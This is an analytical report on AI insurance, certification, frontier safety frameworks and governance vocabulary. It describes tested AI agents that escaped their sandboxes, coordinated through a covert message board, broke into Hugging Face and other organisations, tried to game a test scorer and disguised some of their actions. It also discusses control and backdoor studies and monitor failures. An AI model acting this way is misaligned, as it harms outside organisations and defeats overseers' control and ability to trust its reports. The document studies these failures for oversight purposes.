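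This is a better answer than most auditors can give, but it applies only to clients who buy the insurance. Dattani expects that some products will need testing but not insurance. AIUC collects a fee for certifying those products and loses nothing from claims, so only its reputation discourages a lenient decision. Even when a client is insured, the insurers pay the claims and AIUC risks only its share of the profit.

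AIUC acknowledges some of this in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that reliance on a few providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the certificate covers, ask for the latest quarterly results, and look closely at the Safety and Society domains, where documents alone can satisfy a requirement.

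### What a $50 million limit leaves out

AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. This limit matters little for common failures but a great deal for catastrophes, because an insurer never pays more than the limit:

expected claim = yearly probability × the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller

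Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss and a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the policy covers both events.

| | Common failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 2% | 0.01% |
| Loss if it happens | $500,000 | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $10 million |
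| Expected claim per year | $10,000 | $5,000 |

An insurer can easily price the common failure. It would charge $10,000 plus a margin for costs and profit. If a safeguard halved the risk, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $5,000. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 1,000 times as large, but it adds only $5,000 to the expected claim. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $2,500 in expected claims. If that safeguard cost $100,000, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

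The company that makes the agent would be liable for some of the remaining loss, but it could pay no more than it owns. InsurTech Insights values ElevenLabs at $11 billion, so even if a court took everything ElevenLabs had, most of a $100 billion loss would fall on the victims or on taxpayers.

Cristian Trout, a researcher at AIUC, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm overall, given that insured people may take less care. Trout finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where competition and overconfidence lead AI developers to take too little care. He finds much less potential for small, frequent product failures, because customers and courts already punish companies for those. For example, a shop will drop a voice agent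 that keeps inventing refunds, whether or not the agent is insured. AIUC's policies so far deal mainly with these product failures.

Higher limits would help. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which would raise the insurer's expected claim for the catastrophe in the example from $5,000 to $2 million. But he expects insurers to charge more than 10 per cent of the limit for such an unfamiliar risk, if they offered cover at all. The premium would then be over $2 billion a year, and few companies would buy the policy voluntarily.

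Kvist hopes AIUC can start with losses in the millions, earn insurers' confidence, and work up to tens of billions. For larger losses, he points to US nuclear power, where the law requires operators to have insurance but caps their liability (at around $15 billion, by his account) and leaves the rest to the government.

Trout also takes nuclear power as a model, but doubts the market will produce an equivalent for AI without a law. He proposes that governments require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. American Nuclear Insurers shows how this might reduce risk. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests a cheaper first step, in which the US government would describe hypothetical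 AI catastrophes and ask insurers to estimate the losses, as it already does for terrorist attacks.

The example depends on the size of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. It also treats the two risks as separate, although some precautions reduce both. Narrow permissions might prevent a mistaken refund and also stop an agent from breaking into another company's computers. An insurer that required narrow permissions to prevent mistaken refunds would also reduce the larger risk, without having priced it.

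### Insurers add exclusions for AI

Most companies that use AI rely on their ordinary insurance and have no policy written for AI. Trout reported in December 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, including those from invented answers and copyright claims. These policies rarely mention AI, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s.

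Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Trout cites a law firm's May 2025 report on the spread of these exclusions. He also cites a November 2025 notice that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business whose policy has such an exclusion might not be covered if its chatbot defames someone. It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the new wording. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes companies as caught between unpriced silent coverage and a growing number of exclusions.

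According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a policy covering an AI agent had the same exclusions and one of them applied to the catastrophe in the example, the insurer's expected claim for it would fall from $5,000 to zero.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that many businesses refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, so an activity that nobody will insure is often effectively forbidden. Trout expects many insurers to drop AI from their ordinary policies and sell that coverage separately if governments make AI insurance compulsory, and he thinks this has already begun. A supplier whose ordinary policy stops covering AI has a new reason to pay for an AIUC-1 certificate, even if its agent is no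 more dangerous than before.

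## Certified AI companies whose agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies advertise AI management systems that follow ISO/IEC 42001. Whether certification means that an outsider has checked how they handle dangerous models depends on what the certificates cover, and neither company makes this easy to find out. A customer could easily assume that such a check took place.

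### Dates and scopes

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman, which also audits companies against AIUC-1, issued it under accreditation from ANAB. Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing risk, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. Anthropic later listed external certifications among its safety measures, directly after the testing of new models.

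The announcement does not give the certificate's scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry dated 21 October 2025 for the standard, also without a scope. Since these certificates last three years, Anthropic probably held one throughout 2026. Customers can check this in Schellman's public directory.

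OpenAI gives the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certification but not the date. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the certified management system covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models" and applies to it as both a producer and a provider of AI. The page has a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified", but OpenAI does not name the certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of audited products that the company updated a week after disclosing its incident, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certifications but not this one. The think tank CEPA counts OpenAI among the certificate's holders, so the badge is probably accurate. But these sources don't show customers whether OpenAI already held the certificate in July 2026.

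### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, which helps it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages through a shared internal service and to reach the internet. An internal research model was responsible for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, for a smaller part.

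The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares the agents' behaviour to that of the boat in CoastRunners that collected points instead of finishing the race.

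OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes four occasions:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the message board in June |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
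| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face | Staff stopped the test and blocked it from running again |

The people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders had linked it to the same kind of test eight days earlier. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of. By 8 July the agents had found another way to reach the internet and set up a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved.

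The advice of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which began two weeks later. In its account of that alert, OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who could have overruled them. Its blog post omits the alert and mentions only the team that noticed something in May.

Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that each team saw a different problem. A researcher reading a transcript could see odd model behaviour, a security system could register suspicious network activity, and an engineer could see a service that had stopped working. Singh compares the July restart to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the disaster, NASA managers repeatedly judged technical problems acceptable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier.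 The comparison fits the restart well, because OpenAI seems to have treated a repaired service as sufficient reason to continue. It is harder to apply to the June decision, because nobody outside the company knows the reasons for it.

Singh recommends that a safety team review the findings of both researchers and security staff before a test restarts, with authority to refuse the restart and a duty to record its reasons. OpenAI has promised something similar, with clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. But the rule would have helped only if someone had rated the June alert as severe.

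OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was already using such monitors on much of its training, but not on these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and no one acted on the one in June.

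### Anthropic finds four incidents of its own

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

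Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review. By the time it published its findings on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation. Its first search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of test runs. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident, even though it had cited monitoring when it announced its certificate.

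Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because the models had written that they believed the internet was part of a simulation. It later conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried them most, from various points in its transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

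In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not match real-world behaviour. It also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

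An auditor who interviewed Anthropic's staff at the end of July would have heard the operational explanation and could have confirmed that the company was fixing its test environments. Those fixes would have been a proper response to a nonconformity under ISO/IEC 42001. But the auditor could not have discovered that the explanation was incomplete, because that took experiments on the model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate incident at a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

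### Were the tests within the certified scope?

The published wording does not settle the question for either company. OpenAI's scope covers its role as an AI producer, which could well include testing models before release. But the phrase "consumer and business AI products and models" is ambiguous. If "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, the research model that did most of the damage is probably outside the scope, since OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol would be within the scope as a commercial model, but perhaps not when OpenAI tests it with its safeguards off. Anthropic's public statements are even less informative. The certificates and the companies' statements of applicability might give the answer, and concerned customers could ask for them.

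Even if the tests were in scope, an auditor may not have examined the sandboxes, because auditors of management systems check samples and might have spent their time on customer complaints or training records. The incidents also would not prove that either company had broken the standard, which does not require an organisation to avoid every failure. Nor do they show that certified developers are more careless than others, because nobody has compared them with uncertified developers that searched their records as thoroughly.

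If the tests were out of scope, the certificates did not cover the activity that caused the harm. Whether or not the tests were in scope, a customer could not have learned from a certificate that the companies' agents might get out of their sandboxes, or that OpenAI's staff would let a test continue after an alert.

### What METR could examine

The best outside evidence about the OpenAI incident comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

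METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assignment. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had impossible tasks and wanted the scorer to pass them anyway. METR also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though it saw only small trials of this.

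An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not normally produce such findings. The auditors might ask whether OpenAI has a procedure for reviewing test results, whereas METR's investigators read the results themselves or used software to review them.

The investigators also depended on what OpenAI chose to give them. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected using search terms related to the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit with a much fuller set, which led METR to revise its report substantially. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to publish a weaker report or none at all.

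Before the investigation began, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's response and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the models' reasoning directly. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

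Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR spot-checked the agents' work and found errors. It saw no sign that the agents had lied, but could not rule that out.

METR took no payment, although it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It admits in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Because METR needs the developer's permission, it has a reason not to offend the company it is examining, as does a certification body that depends on its client's fees.

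METR did not examine OpenAI's decisions, so almost everything the public knows about the 27 June alert comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike checked some of the company's findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. A certification auditor might be well placed to ask who received the alert and why the test continued, since management-system audits cover such procedures. But the auditor would report the answers to OpenAI, and customers would learn only whether the company kept its certificate.

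METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents on better terms. The initial eight-week agreement, which can be extended, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Singh argues that evaluators also need a remit that covers a company's decisions, and access that the company cannot withdraw when it dislikes their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. Ideally, independent researchers would then investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation, to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it.

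### Frontier safety frameworks

Both developers also have a frontier safety framework, which covers severe risks much more directly than their certificates do. In this kind of policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model with a "High" capability or further develops one with a "Critical" capability.

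| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Whatever the organisation identifies within its chosen scope | Severe harm from advanced AI capabilities |
| Who sets the limits | The organisation | OpenAI |
| If a system exceeds them | The organisation follows its own procedures | OpenAI must add safeguards before release or further development |
| Who checks | An outside certification body | An internal safety group and a board committee |

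A framework can therefore stop a project even when the delay is expensive. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor cannot order such a delay, but has the advantage of coming from outside the company. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra until it had stricter security in place, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also halted some training of models meant for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

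But the framework did not prevent the break-in, perhaps partly because its safeguards depend on a model's measured capabilities, and OpenAI's agents broke in while the company was still measuring those capabilities. When a developer turns off safeguards to test how dangerous a model is, it needs to assume the worst about the model until the results are in. OpenAI has since decided to rewrite the framework.

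A developer's freedom to rewrite its own rules is also a weakness, because it can loosen them as easily as tighten them. Following a framework may not be enough either. Anthropic had previously argued that there was no immediate need for a safety pause as long as it followed its guardrails. After the incidents, it paused some training to add monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

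A developer could also include its framework in the scope of its certified management system. Outside auditors could then check whether staff ran the required tests and got the required approvals, but ISO/IEC 42001 would give them no basis for deciding whether the developer had set the critical level too high.

### Proposals for stronger outside checks

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants outsiders to make that kind of judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors with secure access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. It has four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even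 if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. METR's six days at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom.

AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access, their independence and what they may publish. Evaluators can use it to avoid negotiating every condition from scratch with a company that could withdraw its invitation, and readers can use it to see where an agreement falls short. But the standard is voluntary, so it cannot force developers to give evaluators access.

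The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives, would make independent verification mandatory. Singh notes that OpenAI has backed this provision, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. A legal duty would reduce the dependence that METR describes, since a developer could not respond to a harsh report by keeping all evaluators out, though it might still hire a more lenient one next time. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that a law should also address who chooses and pays the evaluators.

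The European Commission has had some of these powers since August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU AI Act does not cover internal testing, because it exempts research. If they are right, the law has the same gap as a certificate that covers only products.

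### What customers heard

OpenAI assured customers that the incident had not affected their data or how its products worked, and that its commercial models run with protections the test lacked. It later found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than 100-fold. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. These assurances are relevant to the lender with the loan agent because the agent uses a released model for a harmless task.

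The certificates are less relevant to the organisations that the agents broke into, which were harmed as outsiders even if they were also customers. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI's certificates gave Hugging Face no right to either, so he had to ask in a meeting and on social media.

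Security and legal firms used the incidents to advise their clients. The security vendor Rapid7 recommends giving data-processing software narrow permissions and keeping it separate from other systems. It also tells customers to look for "intent drift", such as when a program unexpectedly starts reading stored passwords. In an alert for organisations that deploy agents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access but did not limit where they could look.

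The lender could follow both pieces of advice by blocking the loan agent's access to everything except the credit bureau and the lender's records, instead of relying on an instruction to stay away, and by watching for unusual activity in its systems. This would protect the lender against its own agent and, to some extent, against someone else's. But the lender still wouldn't know how carefully the developer of its language model runs tests, and the next agent to escape could find the lender's servers.

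## The same words in enterprise governance and in alignment research

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and better monitoring might have stopped them. A lender that uses an AI agent to approve loans also evaluates and monitors it, but mainly to check whether it approves the right loans. Because enterprise governance and alignment research share much of their vocabulary, a buyer who has read about the break-in could easily expect a governance platform to provide the monitoring that OpenAI lacked.

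### Nine shared terms

IBM uses most of the shared words in its articles for customers, including *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* and *AI agent governance*. Its researchers also publish a catalogue of risks and open-source software built around it. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue, and *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents the software.

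*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) outlines the history and main terms of AI safety research. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) examines how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage that work.

| Term | In enterprise governance | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Vejsbjerg and colleagues begin with damage to reputation and legal or financial penalties | Roytburg and Miller include threats to human existence |
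| Alignment | IBM wants models to "stay aligned to their intents" | Roytburg and Miller mean that a model's objectives match the intended ones |
| Safety | AIUC wants agents not to give medical advice or insult people | Roytburg and Miller list robustness, alignment and long-term existential risk |
| Guardrail | Yang and colleagues mean a restriction based on policy rules | Greenblatt and colleagues want restrictions that hold even if the model resists them |
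| Monitoring | IBM mentions tracking agents with guardian agents | OpenAI reads models' written reasoning for signs of an attack |
| Evaluation | IBM scores answers for relevance and faithfulness to their sources | OpenAI measures whether a model can break into computers |
| Red teaming | IBM lists it with malware analysis, as a defence against attackers | Greenblatt and colleagues play a model that wants to fool its overseers |
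| Human oversight | IBM wants a person "in the loop" | Roytburg and Miller describe people supervising systems far more capable than themselves |
| Trust | Bagehorn and colleagues think users and auditors need clear explanations for it | Greenblatt and colleagues trust a model if they are confident it is not scheming |

Usage varies within each field, and frontier developers, who both sell to companies and do alignment research, use the words in both ways.

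"Alignment" is probably the most confusing of the nine terms. IBM's Atlas has nine entries under "value alignment", including toxic output and incomplete advice. A chatbot that answers a tax question without asking which country the customer lives in would have an alignment problem in IBM's sense. An alignment researcher would probably call that an ordinary mistake, unless the model had detected that it needed the country but skipped the question because quick answers had earned better ratings in training. Roytburg and Miller describe a third use among scholars of AI ethics, who ask whose values and interests a system serves. If the loan agent pursued the lender's profits exactly as instructed, these scholars might still object that the applicants had no say in the goal.

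The two fields can even apply "trust" to different models. The lender would like to trust the most capable model it can afford, whereas for Greenblatt and colleagues, a good reason to trust a model is that it is too weak to scheme successfully.

### Use cases and models

A governance team usually starts from a use case. This makes sense because the same language model may be harmless when it suggests recipes but dangerous when it acts as a doctor. With Risk Atlas Nexus, a user describes what an AI system is for, a language model picks the relevant risks from a chosen list, and the user reviews its choices. The software then shows tests and controls linked to each risk. In an example from Vejsbjerg and colleagues, the risks for a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms include data privacy and "confabulation", meaning invented facts.

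Alignment researchers usually study the model itself, because a flaw in it can affect every product built on it. Suppose the model behind the loan agent has learned in training to hide its mistakes. A hospital and an airline using the same model would each describe their own use case, as the lender did, and none of the three descriptions would include the flaw. If something went wrong, each company would see only its own part of the evidence.

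The two fields also differ in the threats they consider. Enterprise governance deals mostly with attackers, careless users, errors and breaches of the law. Alignment researchers also consider that the model itself may work against the people who use it, and Greenblatt and colleagues designed their experiment around this possibility. They instructed GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, to solve programming problems and to hide backdoors in some of the solutions, which would make a program fail only on certain rare inputs. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that they trusted, scored how suspicious each solution looked, and people could inspect only a small share of them. The researchers were looking for safeguards that would still work if a later model intended sabotage, though they did not think GPT-4 did.

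### Whom each field protects, and how it gathers evidence

Vejsbjerg and colleagues mention the firm's reputation and the penalties it could face when they explain why AI risks matter. IBM's slide deck *Agentic AI* (2025) similarly divides AI risks into regulatory, reputational and operational risks. On this view, harm to outsiders matters to a company when somebody can fine it, sue it or embarrass it. Dafoe expected the market to neglect extreme risks for much the same reason.

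IBM's Atlas also has entries on poorly paid workers who label training data, communities that nobody consulted, and carbon emissions. In the March 2025 version, Bagehorn and colleagues warned that jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its restrictions, could lead to fines and reputational harm for businesses. By July they had removed that sentence. The entries and the revision suggest that IBM's researchers care about more than the firm. But the customer decides which entries apply to its use case, and a company that judges an entry irrelevant can record that decision as a sign of good governance.

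Such records are the normal evidence in this field. Yang and colleagues note that most regulatory audits of AI systems rely mainly on documentation. Alignment researchers prefer experiments that could prove them wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal this. They then gave it to four teams that did not know what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could examine the model's inner workings and training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth team, which like the lender could only send the model messages, failed to find it.

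Because the researchers had planted the fault, they could count how many teams found it. Vendors could test governance platforms the same way, by planting a fault in a loan agent and counting how many customers noticed. The test would be imperfect because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. It also couldn't replace all the paperwork. If the agent wrongly rejected hundreds of applicants, a regulator would want to know who had approved the agent, and no test of the model could show that.

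### What IBM's AI Risk Atlas contains

The Atlas is a good document for testing these differences. IBM's researchers wrote it to give companies a shared vocabulary for AI risks, and the questionnaire in IBM's governance product draws on it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents the audit firm Eticas's own list, ranks the Atlas among the most "operationally serious" published frameworks. The paper also notes that specialist audit firms keep their frameworks private, so the Atlas may not be typical. Eticas has a small stake in the comparison because IBM's software includes its list.

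The July 2025 version of the Atlas has 95 entries. Sixteen concern training data, 18 the use of a trained model, 21 its output and 22 agents. The other 18 are "non-technical" and deal with law, governance and society. Very few concern misaligned behaviour, dangerous capabilities or loss of control:

| Subject | Best match | Nearest other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Misaligned actions | Improper data curation, improper retraining |
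| Dangerous capabilities | Dangerous use | Harmful code generation |
| Loss of control | None | Two entries on human agency |

Even a generous count gives seven entries out of 95, and a strict one gives two. The count depends on judgement. For instance, several entries on attacks arguably also belong under dangerous capabilities, but they mostly concern attacks on an AI system, not attacks using one.

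IBM's short entry *Misaligned actions risk for AI* (2025) lists five ways in which an agent's actions can go against human values or policies. Three of them are subjects of alignment research: an agent may apply a learned goal wrongly in a new situation, deceive people to reach its goal, or compromise its values to cooperate with another agent. The other two are biased choices of tools and people using an agent for something it was not meant to do. A compliance manager would probably treat all five as one risk, although a list of permitted uses might prevent unintended use and do nothing about deception.

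"Dangerous use" covers using a model solely to harm others. Bagehorn and colleagues warn that models may have learned harmful information and need careful evaluation, but they don't mention biological weapons or explain how much help from a model would be too much. The entries on human agency describe people who hand decisions to machines and lose the habit of choosing for themselves, which is a real concern but a different one from an AI system that people cannot stop.

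The Atlas does not cover models that behave well because they have noticed a test, but it also includes two entries on testing that come close to this problem. One concerns a metric that measures the wrong thing, as the score in CoastRunners did. The other concerns test inputs that do not match those the system will meet in use. For example, the loan agent might be tested only on applicants with regular salaries when many real applicants are self-employed.

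Counting entries is a poor way to measure how much weight each one gets. A company could decide that misaligned actions matter more than the other 94 risks combined. IBM has also moved towards the alignment researchers' concerns by adding a section on agents, which includes the entry on misaligned actions and was not in the March 2025 version. IBM's list goes further than the IAPP's exam syllabus and Gartner's criteria, neither of which explicitly covers severe risks.

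Customers can choose a different list. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to the open-source software, shows that the software listed 556 risks in November 2025, from sources including NIST, MIT and Credo AI. Some concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the lender would probably see little reason to select those risks for a loan agent.

IBM's priorities partly reflect a forecast about which AI risks will come first. In IBM's *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?*, Kush Varshney, who helped write the Atlas, discusses the "paperclip" scenario, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine pursues the goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense. He considers such a disaster still far off and names more imminent problems, such as agents that send inappropriate emails or switch machines on and off unexpectedly. The July 2026 break-ins were much worse than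 an inappropriate email but nowhere near as bad as the paperclip scenario.

### The International AI Safety Report's categories

The comparison also needs a document from people who study severe risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, assess the risks of general-purpose AI for governments and the public. They use three categories, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains. Malicious use means that someone intentionally causes harm with AI. Malfunctions are cases where AI systems fail or operate outside their intended limits, and systemic risks are broader harms from widespread use. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists the risks in each category, most of which have some counterpart in the Atlas:

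| Category | Risk in the Safety Report | Nearest entries in IBM's Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal activity | Nonconsensual use, dangerous use |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Spreading disinformation |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Harmful code generation, in part |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Dangerous use, without naming either |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Hallucination, poor model accuracy and others |
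| Malfunctions | Loss of control | None |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Two entries on jobs |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Two entries on human agency |

The Atlas covers everyday failures and effects on society well, with 12 entries on effects on society. It also covers copyright, data transfers and software licences, none of which has its own heading in the Safety Report. Company lawyers need that material, so the Atlas is more useful to them than the Safety Report.

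The sources differ most clearly on cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues worry about people who use AI to attack others. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary for security professionals, describes ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware for sale on underground markets. Twelve of the Atlas's entries instead cover attacks on AI systems, in which someone manipulates a model or the prompts it receives. The entry closest to the attacks described in the Safety Report is harmful code generation, which covers code that damages or unintentionally affects other systems. A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to worry about attacks on it, but third parties may worry more about attacks the chatbot could help someone carry out.

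Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a hypothesis, in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and regaining control would be very costly or impossible. OpenAI's break-in did not reach that point because staff stopped the test once they understood what was happening. It would fit under misaligned actions in the Atlas, where a company would find only a general warning that such actions can harm people.

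### Who writes papers with whom

Separate vocabularies would matter less if the people who use them worked together. Roytburg and Miller measured how much academic researchers in AI safety and AI ethics do so. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45 per cent matched only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent both.

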